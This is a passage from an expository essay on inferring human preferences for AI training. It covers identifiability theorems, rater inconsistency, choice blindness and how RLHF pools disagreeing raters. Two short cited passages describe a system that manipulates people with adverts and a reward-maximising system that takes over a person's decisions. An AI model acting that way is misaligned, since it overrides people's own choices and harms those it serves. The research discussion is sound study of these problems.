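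By Gul and Pesendorfer's principle, all five rows of the table are the same theory because they imply the same choices. The shopping system still has to act on one row, and which row it uses changes what ends up in the kitchen. A mentalist holds that one row is right, but the choices don't reveal which.

A model that separates the planner from the reward can still describe manipulation in a way that a bare pattern cannot. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* considers, in an appendix, a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and concludes from their purchases that they like the products. If preferences are patterns, these people's preferences have changed and the system is serving them well. With a separate planner, we can say that they want what they always wanted and that the system has overridden their ability to pursue it. The appendix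 also warns that a system that maximises an irrational person's true reward gains by taking over her decisions whenever she would decide less than perfectly.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists constantly face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this habit does not rule out a planner that minimises reward, even though such a planner seems contrived. They measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

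A short program can compute the person's policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. But some bad pairs can be built from the policy with very little extra code. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and says that she picks the best option. In the kitchen example, this is the first row of the table and looks sensible, but applied to her whole life it means that she has never made a mistake. Another combines the fixed routine with a reward of zero. A third negates the reward in the first pair and says that she picks the worst option. All three are about as simple as any compatible pair can be.

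A realistic pair probably needs more information, because it has to reproduce all her behaviour and also separate her tastes from her errors and specify the size of each error. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A realistic planner must include the strength of this effect, which seems to be greater for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong argues in *Preferences and biases, the information argument* that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour does, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

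This last step is a conjecture, which they support by arguing that human judgments of rationality are complicated and variable. The result about opposite signs doesn't depend on it. Whatever the realistic pair is, reversing both signs produces a pair of nearly the same length, so simplicity gives almost no reason to prefer R to −R.

Program length depends on the programming language, which leaves a loophole. Someone could design a language in which the right pair is the single symbol 0, but only someone who already knew the right pair would have a reason to choose that language. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore restrict the result to reasonable languages, in which steps such as reversing a sign take little code. Changing the measure of complexity doesn't help much either. They extend the result to measures that also count running time. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be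 about equally complex would exclude the three bad pairs above, but other bad pairs could spread the complexity between the two parts.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem is about what behaviour determines, so it does not show that people have no real preferences. Armstrong draws nearly that conclusion in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*. He argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation other people adopt, not a fact about the person, and that they feel like a fact because evolution gave us all much the same machinery for empathy. A reader called Veedrac replied that anyone who denies that he prefers a happy life to pure agony is wrong about the world. Veedrac compared preference to temperature. A scale can give hotter things larger or smaller numbers, and both choices are equally simple, but that does not make heat a matter of interpretation.

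The thermometer comparison helps the mentalist, but it also suggests that a learner needs more than a record of choices. People can tell whether a higher reading means hotter or colder because they can already recognise some hot things and some cold ones. A record of choices gives the learner no such known examples of high and low reward.

Looking inside a person might settle what she prefers when her choices cannot. In another appendix, Mindermann and Armstrong imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, which give her a full house, and only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat her. Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob, and have judged from his manner that he will probably win, which would flatter him. In this situation the two reward functions are exact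 negatives of each other. If Alice were a program, one could read her code to see whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But this works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning stands for that, and the variables in a brain have no labels.

Asking her what she wants does not settle the question, because her answers are also part of her policy, and a planner that always picks the worst option can account for them too. Her answers become evidence of what she wants only if the learner assumes that people are mostly sincere and know their own minds. The second assumption can be badly wrong. In *Learning "known" information when the information is not actually known*, Armstrong imagines a system that asks someone what he really wants. He says money, and confirms it when asked if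 he is sure. If the system assumes he knows his true reward function, it starts maximising money. If it assumes he has only partial, rough models of what he wants, it goes on to ask about having a lot of money but nothing to buy and nobody's respect.

### Assumptions that choices cannot supply

Mindermann and Armstrong think the solution is to state some normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the reward function or the planner that nobody can deduce from observation. People must already rely on such assumptions, because they constantly judge what others want and where they went wrong, and often agree, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Mindermann and Armstrong connect this with David Hume's argument that a description of what is the case cannot imply what ought to be without an added premise.

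Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much such assumptions contribute. They simulated agents that moved around small grids in search of reward. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, gave in to nearby temptations, or misjudged the risk of slipping, and half of the agents also made random errors. A learner saw the agents' behaviour and had to infer their rewards without knowing their biases. The researchers scored it by how much of the achievable reward one could collect by planning perfectly with the rewards it inferred:

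| What the learner assumed or knew | Average share of achievable reward |
|---|---|
| Agents plan perfectly | 67.0% |
| Agents follow the Boltzmann rule | 79.7% |
| Agents have unknown biases but plan nearly perfectly | 86.4% |
| Agents have unknown biases, and some of their rewards are known | 89.5% |
| Agents have unknown biases, with no further assumption | 2.6% |

The learner in the last row, which made no further assumption, learned almost nothing about what the agent wanted but still predicted its moves better than the learner that assumed nearly perfect planning. Shah and colleagues moved the walls and had each learner predict what the perfect planner would do in the new grids. The learner with no further assumption got 72.4% of the moves right, and the other got 63.6%.

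The results also favour learning people's biases over assuming the Boltzmann rule, but with two reservations. First, the learner benefited from assuming that agents plan almost perfectly, which was true of most of the simulated agents. The results don't show whether people plan this well, or in which parts of their lives. Second, the learner imitated the agents' planning with a neural network. For the perfect planner, this reduced the score from 98.1%, with an exact model, to about 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning biases.

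A thin preference model therefore contains the strong normative assumption that people tend to choose what is better for them and err only at random. Defending the model as a description includes defending that assumption, which can't be done from a record of choices alone.

Armstrong has suggested a much richer assumption. A system that already understands human concepts could be told to read a collection of psychology research and take it as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would lead to the right assumptions, he said it would not, but that he expected it to get closer than other approaches.

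### Learning from labelled examples

People learn what "wanting" means by seeing cases that others describe as someone wanting a walk, or wanting to fit in, until they can recognise new ones. A system could learn in the same way, by first learning to predict people and then forming a rough concept of motives from examples that people had labelled. The theorem does not rule this out, because the labels add information that the behaviour did not contain.

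Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) built a formal version in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They trained a network on behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learned to infer rewards directly from behaviour without any model of how people choose. They proved that with enough data, and under some technical conditions, the method does as well as any method could with the behaviour available. In simulated tasks, a robot arm had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but the demonstrations were only gestures towards the goal, with nothing picked up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress.

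Some of their demonstrators in a simpler reaching task moved confidently to the wrong place, either at a fixed offset from the goal or at its mirror image. The network learned to correct for these errors because they were consistent enough to undo. Such a demonstrator is a fair analogue of a person who minimises −R. A learner that has seen labelled cases of people like her can identify her, which is impossible from behaviour alone.

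The guarantee holds only if the new behaviour comes from the same source as the training examples. In the simulations, when the labelled situations did not cover everything the robot might try, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit. The labels were also exact because they came from the simulator. Schwarzer and colleagues describe learning from estimated rewards as an open problem. With real people there is no simulator, so somebody has to decide whether to label a tired person's evening snack "wanted crisps" or "gave in to crisps".

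Such judgments vary. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A system trained on such labels would learn its labellers' view of human motives. That may be good enough for everyday cases. Human writing is full of remarks about what people want and regret, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may already approximate the meaning of many evaluative words by imitating such writing. But most of the labels concern ordinary situations, and an ambitious value learner would have to apply them to futures that nobody has described.

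### Mistakes as a sensible use of limited thought

Resource rationality offers a more principled constraint on the planner. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) defines it as a form of analysis that includes mental effort in the agent's utility function, so that a good decision rule balances expected results against that effort. Many apparent biases then look like ways to save effort. In examples from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, habits let people avoid planning when time is short, and people overestimate dramatic dangers because they consider only a few possibilities and sensibly include the extreme ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose building resource rationality into reward learning and think that, unlike a preference for simplicity, it may avoid the problem that Mindermann and Armstrong found.

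In the kitchen example, suppose that fruit is worth 1 more to the woman than crisps, that she reaches for crisps when she doesn't think, and that the effort of thinking subtracts 0.4 when she is rested and 1.5 when she is tired. Thinking leaves her 0.6 better off on a rested evening, so she thinks and takes fruit, but it would leave her 0.5 worse off on a tired evening, so she takes crisps. The model reproduces her behaviour with a steady preference for fruit. It also implies that the shopping system would help her by providing fruit she can eat without having to think about it.

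A learner that assumes resource rationality can reject two of the five rows in the table. If the woman wanted crisps every evening, or crisps when rested and fruit when tired, she would be choosing worst exactly when thinking takes the least effort. The learner can therefore rule out the woman who minimises −R, which is real progress.

But two unwelcome rows remain. If she wants crisps when tired and fruit when rested, she is perfectly resource-rational even if thinking takes her no time or effort. If she wants nothing in particular, any routine is as good as another. The assumption constrains her planner but leaves her reward function almost unconstrained. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise a similar problem with utility functions. When someone buys ten apples and then two oranges, one function that fits assigns a utility of 1 to exactly that sequence of purchases. They suggest treating functions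 that are too hard to compute as implausible, but neither of the reward functions in the two remaining rows is hard to compute. A learner would also need to assume something about rewards, for instance that what is good for a person doesn't change with every mood.

Mindermann and Armstrong considered resource rationality but thought it extremely difficult to apply in practice. They also objected that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. This second objection applies to versions that explain biases by how well they worked for our ancestors, but it has little force against a model in which the woman saves effort for her own purposes. Resource rationality is still difficult to apply, but researchers are addressing one cognitive limit at a time. *More Than Irrational* (2025) presents a general model of people with limited memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware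 inverse planning* (2025) draws on the idea that people save attention by planning with simplified pictures of the world.

This approach gives more weight to decisions people make after longer thought, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count as an advantage. It links people's preferences to how they would act if they were more reflective and better informed. So the fruit that the woman in the kitchen chose when rested counts for more than the crisps she chose when tired. Many people would agree with that judgment, but it doesn't come from the record of her choices.

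## How well thin models fit people's judgments

People's choices can show where a thin preference model is wrong, but they can't prove it right. When someone compares two options, the model assumes that she had a preference before being asked, that one number for each option represents it, and that her answer follows the choice rule. Evidence against one of these assumptions may not count against the others. An engineer can replace a faulty choice rule, but a new rule won't help if the rater had no preference before being asked.

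### Total reward or departure from the best course

Raters often compare stretches of behaviour, such as the short video clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors. To apply the Boltzmann rule to a clip, an engineer needs one number for the whole clip. The usual number is the partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed using regret instead, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best course. If chance plays no part,

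regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a given situation. A clip that contains only the best available moves has zero regret, and any mistake makes the regret positive.

Their example is a car moving fast near a brick wall. In one clip the car heads for the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, a car that was about to crash gets away with a scrape. Suppose that a scrape costs 1, a crash costs 100, and nothing else matters:

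| Clip | V(start) | Partial return | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads for the wall | 0 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| Escapes with a scrape | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 1, the partial return model predicts that 73% of raters will prefer the first clip, because nothing bad happens before it ends. The regret model predicts that nearly everyone will prefer the second clip, and Knox and colleagues suspect that their readers would too.

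Both models use the Boltzmann rule and a single reward function, and differ only in the quantity the rule compares. Evidence for the regret model therefore counts against the usual choice rule, but not against thin models in general.

Knox and colleagues first compared the two models in theory. They asked whether unlimited answers from raters who follow a model would determine the best way to act, and proved that they would for the regret model. Such answers give a ranking of every possible clip. The clips at the top have zero regret, so they contain only best moves, and any reward function that reproduces the ranking must have the same best moves. The proof holds whether or not raters make random errors.

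Partial return lacks this property in several common situations. For example, if a gamble yields 11 or −10 with equal probability and playing safe yields 0, the gamble is worth taking because it averages 0.5. If the win were 9, the gamble would average −0.5 and not be worth taking. Raters who judged by partial return and never made errors would give the same answers in both cases, because they would prefer a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss. Random errors help distinguish the cases, since their frequency indicates how large the gaps are.

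Errors in people's choices don't help identify the reward when a task can end sooner or later. Adding a constant to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can reverse the goal. An agent that loses 1 per step tries to end the task quickly, but if 2 is added to each step's reward, it gains 1 per step and avoids ending the task. If each clip is a single step, comparisons based on partial return also don't show how much future rewards should count relative to present ones.

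These proofs concern what ideal raters would reveal. To find out how people answer, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them a game in which a delivery van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move usually cost a dollar or two. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They measured fit by cross-entropy loss, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the answers people gave. The last column below converts the loss into a typical probability (a geometric mean):

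| Model | Loss on new answers | Typical probability of the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model fits people's judgments better than the partial return model, but neither fits closely. Part of the poor fit comes from people who answered "same", because both formulas assign that answer zero probability. The researchers had also deliberately made the best route hard to work out, so people could not always recognise a clip with low regret. Still, people considered more than the rewards within a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, they tended to prefer the route that improved the van's prospects more.

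A model that fit people's judgments poorly could still produce good driving. With about 180 or more preferences, both models yielded reward functions that made the van drive nearly as well as possible. With fewer, the regret model succeeded more often. These results include a second batch of preferences that the researchers collected purely to help the partial return model. Without that batch, the van trained with partial return drove worse than one moving at random.

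Teaching people the rewards made this a clean test of the choice rule. But because the subjects were given a dollar value to maximise, their answers don't show whether one number could represent what they care about in their own lives, or whether they would have had a preference without being taught the rewards.

A much smaller robotics study, *Residual Reward Models* (2025), also found that people's choices didn't always follow partial return. Five volunteers compared robot movements on a screen that showed each one's total reward. In some comparisons, most of them still chose the movement with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect.

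The two models give identical predictions when both clips start from the same situation, run to the end of the task and involve no chance. Many comparisons of chatbot answers are close to this case, since the answers share a prompt and engineers treat each one as a complete, single-step decision. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), which tries to train raters to follow a chosen model, notes that this practice effectively removes the difference between the two models. The problem in the car and wall example therefore matters more for robots, and for long conversations in which one reply sets up the next, than for a single answer to a factual question.

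In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when engineers assume people judge by partial return but people actually judge by regret. The engineers then in effect estimate the optimal advantage, which is how much worse each move is than the best move in the same situation. The best move scores zero and every other move scores less. If engineers mistake these scores for rewards, a system that maximises them still acts correctly, because the highest total it can achieve is zero, which it gets by always making the best move.

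This is exactly true only when the estimates are perfect. If errors push some scores above zero, the system may be able to collect reward by looping instead of finishing the task. Knox and colleagues found that the wrong assumption does little harm once engineers deal with this problem, which they offer as a reason partial return works so well in practice even though it describes people poorly.

### Raters' beliefs about the system

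Regret compares a clip with the best possible course and assumes flawless driving after the clip ends, but a rater may expect worse driving. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer road away from it. The short road is better only if the driver is skilled, so a rater's answer should depend on how well she thinks the car can drive. The paper's preference model keeps the Boltzmann rule but scores each move by what would follow if the system acted as the rater expects.

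To test whether such beliefs matter, they asked people to help improve a self-driving car by comparing 15 pairs of simulated drives. Both drives in a pair were legal, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Before rating, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched neither video. People who had seen the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than people who had seen good driving (p = 0.015).

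The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the control group. Of the 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks. The final analysis used 46 from each group and only the answers in which they reported extreme confidence. The experiment is decent evidence that beliefs can change ratings, but it gives little idea of how much they do in ordinary work.

This finding is evidence against any choice rule in which the clip and the rater's goals alone determine the probability of each choice. The rater's preferences could still be represented by a single number, since someone who only wanted to minimise a weighted sum of accidents and delay would also become more cautious after watching a crash. As in Guala's example of the two men in the pizzeria, an engineer who ignores raters' beliefs may conclude that they dislike speed when they only distrust the driver.

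Simulations suggest that ratings based on wrong beliefs about an agent's abilities can make it perform worse. Dandekar and colleagues generated ratings for an agent crossing a small grid with cliffs. When the agent never moved at random, ratings that assumed this led to an average score of 7.9, while ratings that assumed random moves half the time led to 3.5. When it did move at random half the time, ratings based on accurate beliefs led to −7.4, while ratings that assumed no random moves led to −8.5 because the agent learned to walk near the edge. But when 10% of its moves were random, assuming none were led to a better score than accurate beliefs did, 3.1 against 1.5.

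### Asking the same question twice

People sometimes give different answers to the same question, as the Boltzmann rule predicts they will even if their preferences are fixed. Someone who picks answer A with probability 0.8 each time, independently, will give the same answer on two occasions with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) examines whether people like chatbots to use personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same 75 pairs of answers twice, three days apart, and preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% for pairs where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". A thin model predicts that people will repeat stronger preferences more often, but a gap of this size among 75 pairs could easily be chance.

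A larger study and better test is *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including number of dependent children, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The analysis covered 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated comparison between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison.

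The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with a weight for each feature, to each person's answers, leaving out the repeated comparisons. They used the model to estimate how close the two options in each repeated comparison were for that person. People were less consistent when the estimated scores were closer, as the Boltzmann rule predicts. Thin models do well at describing people who usually repeat their choice when one option is clearly better and waver when the options are close.

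Keswani and colleagues find that the instability varies with how hard the comparison is, how many features the person considers and how long she deliberates, and they conclude that it is not just random noise. The link with difficulty is consistent with a thin model, whose noise also grows as options get closer in value. But the other two links suggest that something is missing, because a Boltzmann rule with a fixed β does not represent deliberation.

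There was also evidence that the weights themselves changed. When the researchers fitted a separate model to each session, a person's models agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew. A neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and models were both less stable than the median than for people who were stable on both. One fixed reward function could not represent the less stable group across all sessions, even though a single number could still represent what they thought on any given day.

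The answers alone don't show why they changed. Some people relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or had decided what mattered. An engineer would want to ignore changes caused by tiredness but learn from those that reflected a decision about what mattered. An earlier study with fewer participants, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), also found unstable answers when people faced the same kidney decisions on ten occasions over two weeks.

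Interviews suggest that some people form their preferences partly by explaining them. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), when the interviewer asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Others wanted more information about the patients and said it might change their initial judgment.

### Whether there was a preference to report

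*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that engineers should check whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. It draws on two older findings. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question on different occasions were almost unrelated. Such answers are called non-attitudes, because the people who give them have no opinion but answer anyway, often to be cooperative. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic later found that people often construct preferences while answering, from whatever the question brings to mind. They may choose one option but give the other a higher rating, or respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

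When people have no attitude toward two options and choose between them at random, their answers cause limited error in a thin model, because with enough ratings the two options get equal scores. Preferences that people construct while answering cause more trouble when they depend on the wording of the question or the order of the options, because the fitted reward function then assigns reward to those features as if people valued them.

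Ghafouri and colleagues looked for both in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot answers, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. In PRISM they found 683 pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated. The ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of these pairs. In PluriHarms they examined 281 pairs of ratings for prompts with the same meaning but different wording. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these pairs and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

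They then classified 44 cases in which someone had given very different ratings to exactly the same exchange in PRISM. They called 25 of them non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, four measurement errors and one a genuine but unsettled preference. One rater had given a chatbot's reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another had given 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

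These proportions do not apply to ratings in general, because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency. The classification also depends partly on what is being rated. A varying score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because there seems to be nothing in a greeting to have an attitude about. But the rater may have found the greeting fine each time and been unsure what score out of 100 a fine greeting should get. Asking raters to compare two answers avoids that problem.

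In one study, raters who were more consistent than the median rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than less consistent raters did. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent ratings were only symmetric noise, removing them should not shift the average in one direction.

Another possible explanation is that the filter selects strict raters as well as careful ones, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. The result does undermine the choice rule's assumption that raters' errors cancel out, but it doesn't establish which verdicts were right.

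They also accept that the standard model is reasonable when raters agree on what they are judging, already have stable views, and use an interface that doesn't distort those views. They think many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions, but questions about political neutrality, emotional support or harm often don't. They grant that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference worth learning from.

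Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested what psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, which *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* summarises, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice. Sometimes the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected. People failed to point this out at the time in 87% of the swaps, and some praised features that only the rejected face had.

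Wu did the same with chatbot answers. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs and wrote reasons for some of their choices. On four occasions the page displayed the answer they had rejected and told them they had chosen it. They objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Their written reasons fell into four groups:

| What the person wrote | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
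| Objected that this was not the answer they chose | 9.0% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Gave reasons that fitted the swapped answer | 21.0% |
| Gave reasons too vague to fit either | 35.5% |

One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

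This result damages thin models less than the 91% figure suggests. The computer had recorded each choice before the swap, so the experiment did not test whether people would make the same choice again. A person can have a good reason for preferring one of two unfamiliar texts and forget a moment later which one they preferred. In about a third of the swaps, the reasons still fitted the original choice, which suggests that some of the preference remained. The 21% who defended the swapped answer are better evidence that people can make up reasons afterwards, so asking raters to explain their choices may not repair thin models.

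People may also notice a swap without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, swapped photographs that 41 people had chosen and measured their pupils. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and 92% either then or after the researchers explained the trick and asked which pictures had been swapped. Their pupils also widened at swaps they had not mentioned, as pupils do when people are surprised. Most of the participants who never spoke up said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. In Wu's experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, so the true rate of blindness there is probably below 91%. The photograph study can't show how far below, because photographs are easier to remember than chatbot answers.

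In a separate experiment, Wu measured how much damage unstable answers could do if they reached the training data. He reversed some of the choices in a large preference dataset and fitted reward models to it. Reversing 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points, so an engineer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice. Which choices he reversed mattered more, since reversing the 30% of pairs with the clearest difference in reward left most of the signal intact, while reversing the closest 30% nearly destroyed it. People also waver most on close pairs, but a wavering rater gives the wrong answer only some of the time, whereas Wu reversed every close pair he selected.

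### Options that people cannot rank

Some people have settled values and still can't say which of two options is better. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) distinguishes raters who lack information or face an ambiguous question from raters whose objectives conflict. More information could resolve the first difficulty but not necessarily the second.

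*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that forcing someone to choose between options she can't rank can make her look irrational when she isn't. Suppose she values both kindness and frankness in an answer but has no fixed rate of exchange between them. When forced to choose, she may give more weight to kindness on one occasion and to frankness on another. The Boltzmann rule treats this variation as error in choosing between two answers with nearly equal rewards. Slightly improving one answer could help to show whether she finds the two equally good or is torn between them. In the first case she should prefer the improved answer, while in the second she may be just as torn as before.

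This would be evidence against representing preferences with a single number, and a better choice rule would not fix the problem. But most preference data can't show how often it happens, because raters have to pick a side. Even when researchers let raters decline to pick, they tend to discard those answers, as Christiano and colleagues did. Knox and colleagues likewise discarded every "can't tell" answer.

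Cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, are easier to detect. In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) found a cyclic component too large to be sampling noise in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots. Xing attributes it to limited attention, which makes a vote depend on which differences people happen to notice. If this is right, an even split may mean that two answers are equally good or that the difference between them is hard to spot, and we generally can't tell which from the votes alone.

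The cycles show that a single score per chatbot misdescribes the votes as a whole. Each voter's own preferences could still be consistent, because consistent voters who disagree with one another can produce a cycle when their votes are combined.

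## One reward function fitted to many people

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single reward function to them. When the raters disagree, that function may describe none of them, even if each one follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Two groups, one score

Suppose that 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B by a gap of 1, that 30% prefer B by a gap of 4, and that β = 1 for everyone.

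| | Gap in favour of A | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| Larger group (70%) | 1 | 0.73 |
| Smaller group (30%) | −4 | 0.02 |
| Fitted to the pooled choices | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Average of people's gaps | −0.5 | – |

A wins 52% of the pooled comparisons, so a system that maximises the fitted reward gives everyone A. But B's average utility is higher by 0.5. The two rankings differ because the logistic curve flattens as the gap in utility grows. A gap of 4 moves the probability of a person's choice only about twice as far from 50% as a gap of 1 does.

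The fitted gap of 0.07 describes people who can hardly tell the answers apart, and nobody in this population is like that. Asking everyone twice would reveal the mistake. People who each had a gap of 0.07 and answered independently each time would repeat their first answer 50% of the time, whereas these people would repeat it 71% of the time. With only one anonymous comparison per person, the two populations cannot be told apart, even though average utility favours A in one and B in the other.

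The conclusion that B is better also assumes that utilities can be compared between people, so that a unit of reward matters as much to one person as to another. We can't establish this from choices, because strong preferences and careful judgment can produce the same choices. If the smaller group instead has a gap of 1 and β = 4, the average gap is 0.4 in favour of A, and the pooled model correctly picks A.

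### Pooling as a voting rule

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

The proof uses the fact that the best-fitting model predicts the right overall share of wins for each answer. If it predicted too few wins for an answer, raising that answer's reward would improve the fit. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so ranking the answers by reward gives the same order as ranking them by share of wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), traces the key equation to Ernst Zermelo's work on scoring tournaments. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and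 a separate, freely adjustable reward for each answer.

Borda favours answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some people love. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give an example with three equally large groups of readers:

| Summary | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
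| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of its comparisons with each of the others, so RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO) both rank it first. Halpern and colleagues report two views of this result: that it is a sensible compromise, and that it is a bias towards blandness.

The ranking also depends on which alternatives the engineers include. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, increasing a third answer's share of the sample from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, however much data the engineers collect. The researchers found the same sensitivity in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. The Borda winner was the third of the four possible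 replies, which no group ranked first, while the fourth, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. A modest change in how often each reply appeared in the comparisons changed the Borda winner.

### Differences the data do not record

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but is not an input to the reward function. Disagreement between raters is one example. They imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which slightly benefits most users and seriously harms the few who need the money.

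They also tested a real dataset in which raters had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They fitted a reward function to each part and another to the whole dataset, then used all three to score pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The function fitted to harmlessness ratings scored the harmful answer higher in 4% of pairs, the one fitted to helpfulness ratings in 52%, and the one fitted to everything in 25%.

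Their remedy learns a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that something unrecorded is affecting the ratings. Ranking answers by the low end of the range reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary questions about helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. This method doesn't require knowing which instructions a rater followed.

Some hidden differences are harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that the pooled ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. The two groups who disagree about A and B don't meet this condition, because the smaller group is much further from the average than the larger one.

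### How much average utility pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang measured the possible loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment* (NeurIPS 2025). They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the population where this ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means people may get half the average utility they could have had.

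They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. On that scale, the example with A and B has β = 4. If each group's worse answer is worth 0, A has an average utility of 0.175 and B has 0.3, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.7. Their formulas give these limits when nothing restricts how far training can move the model:

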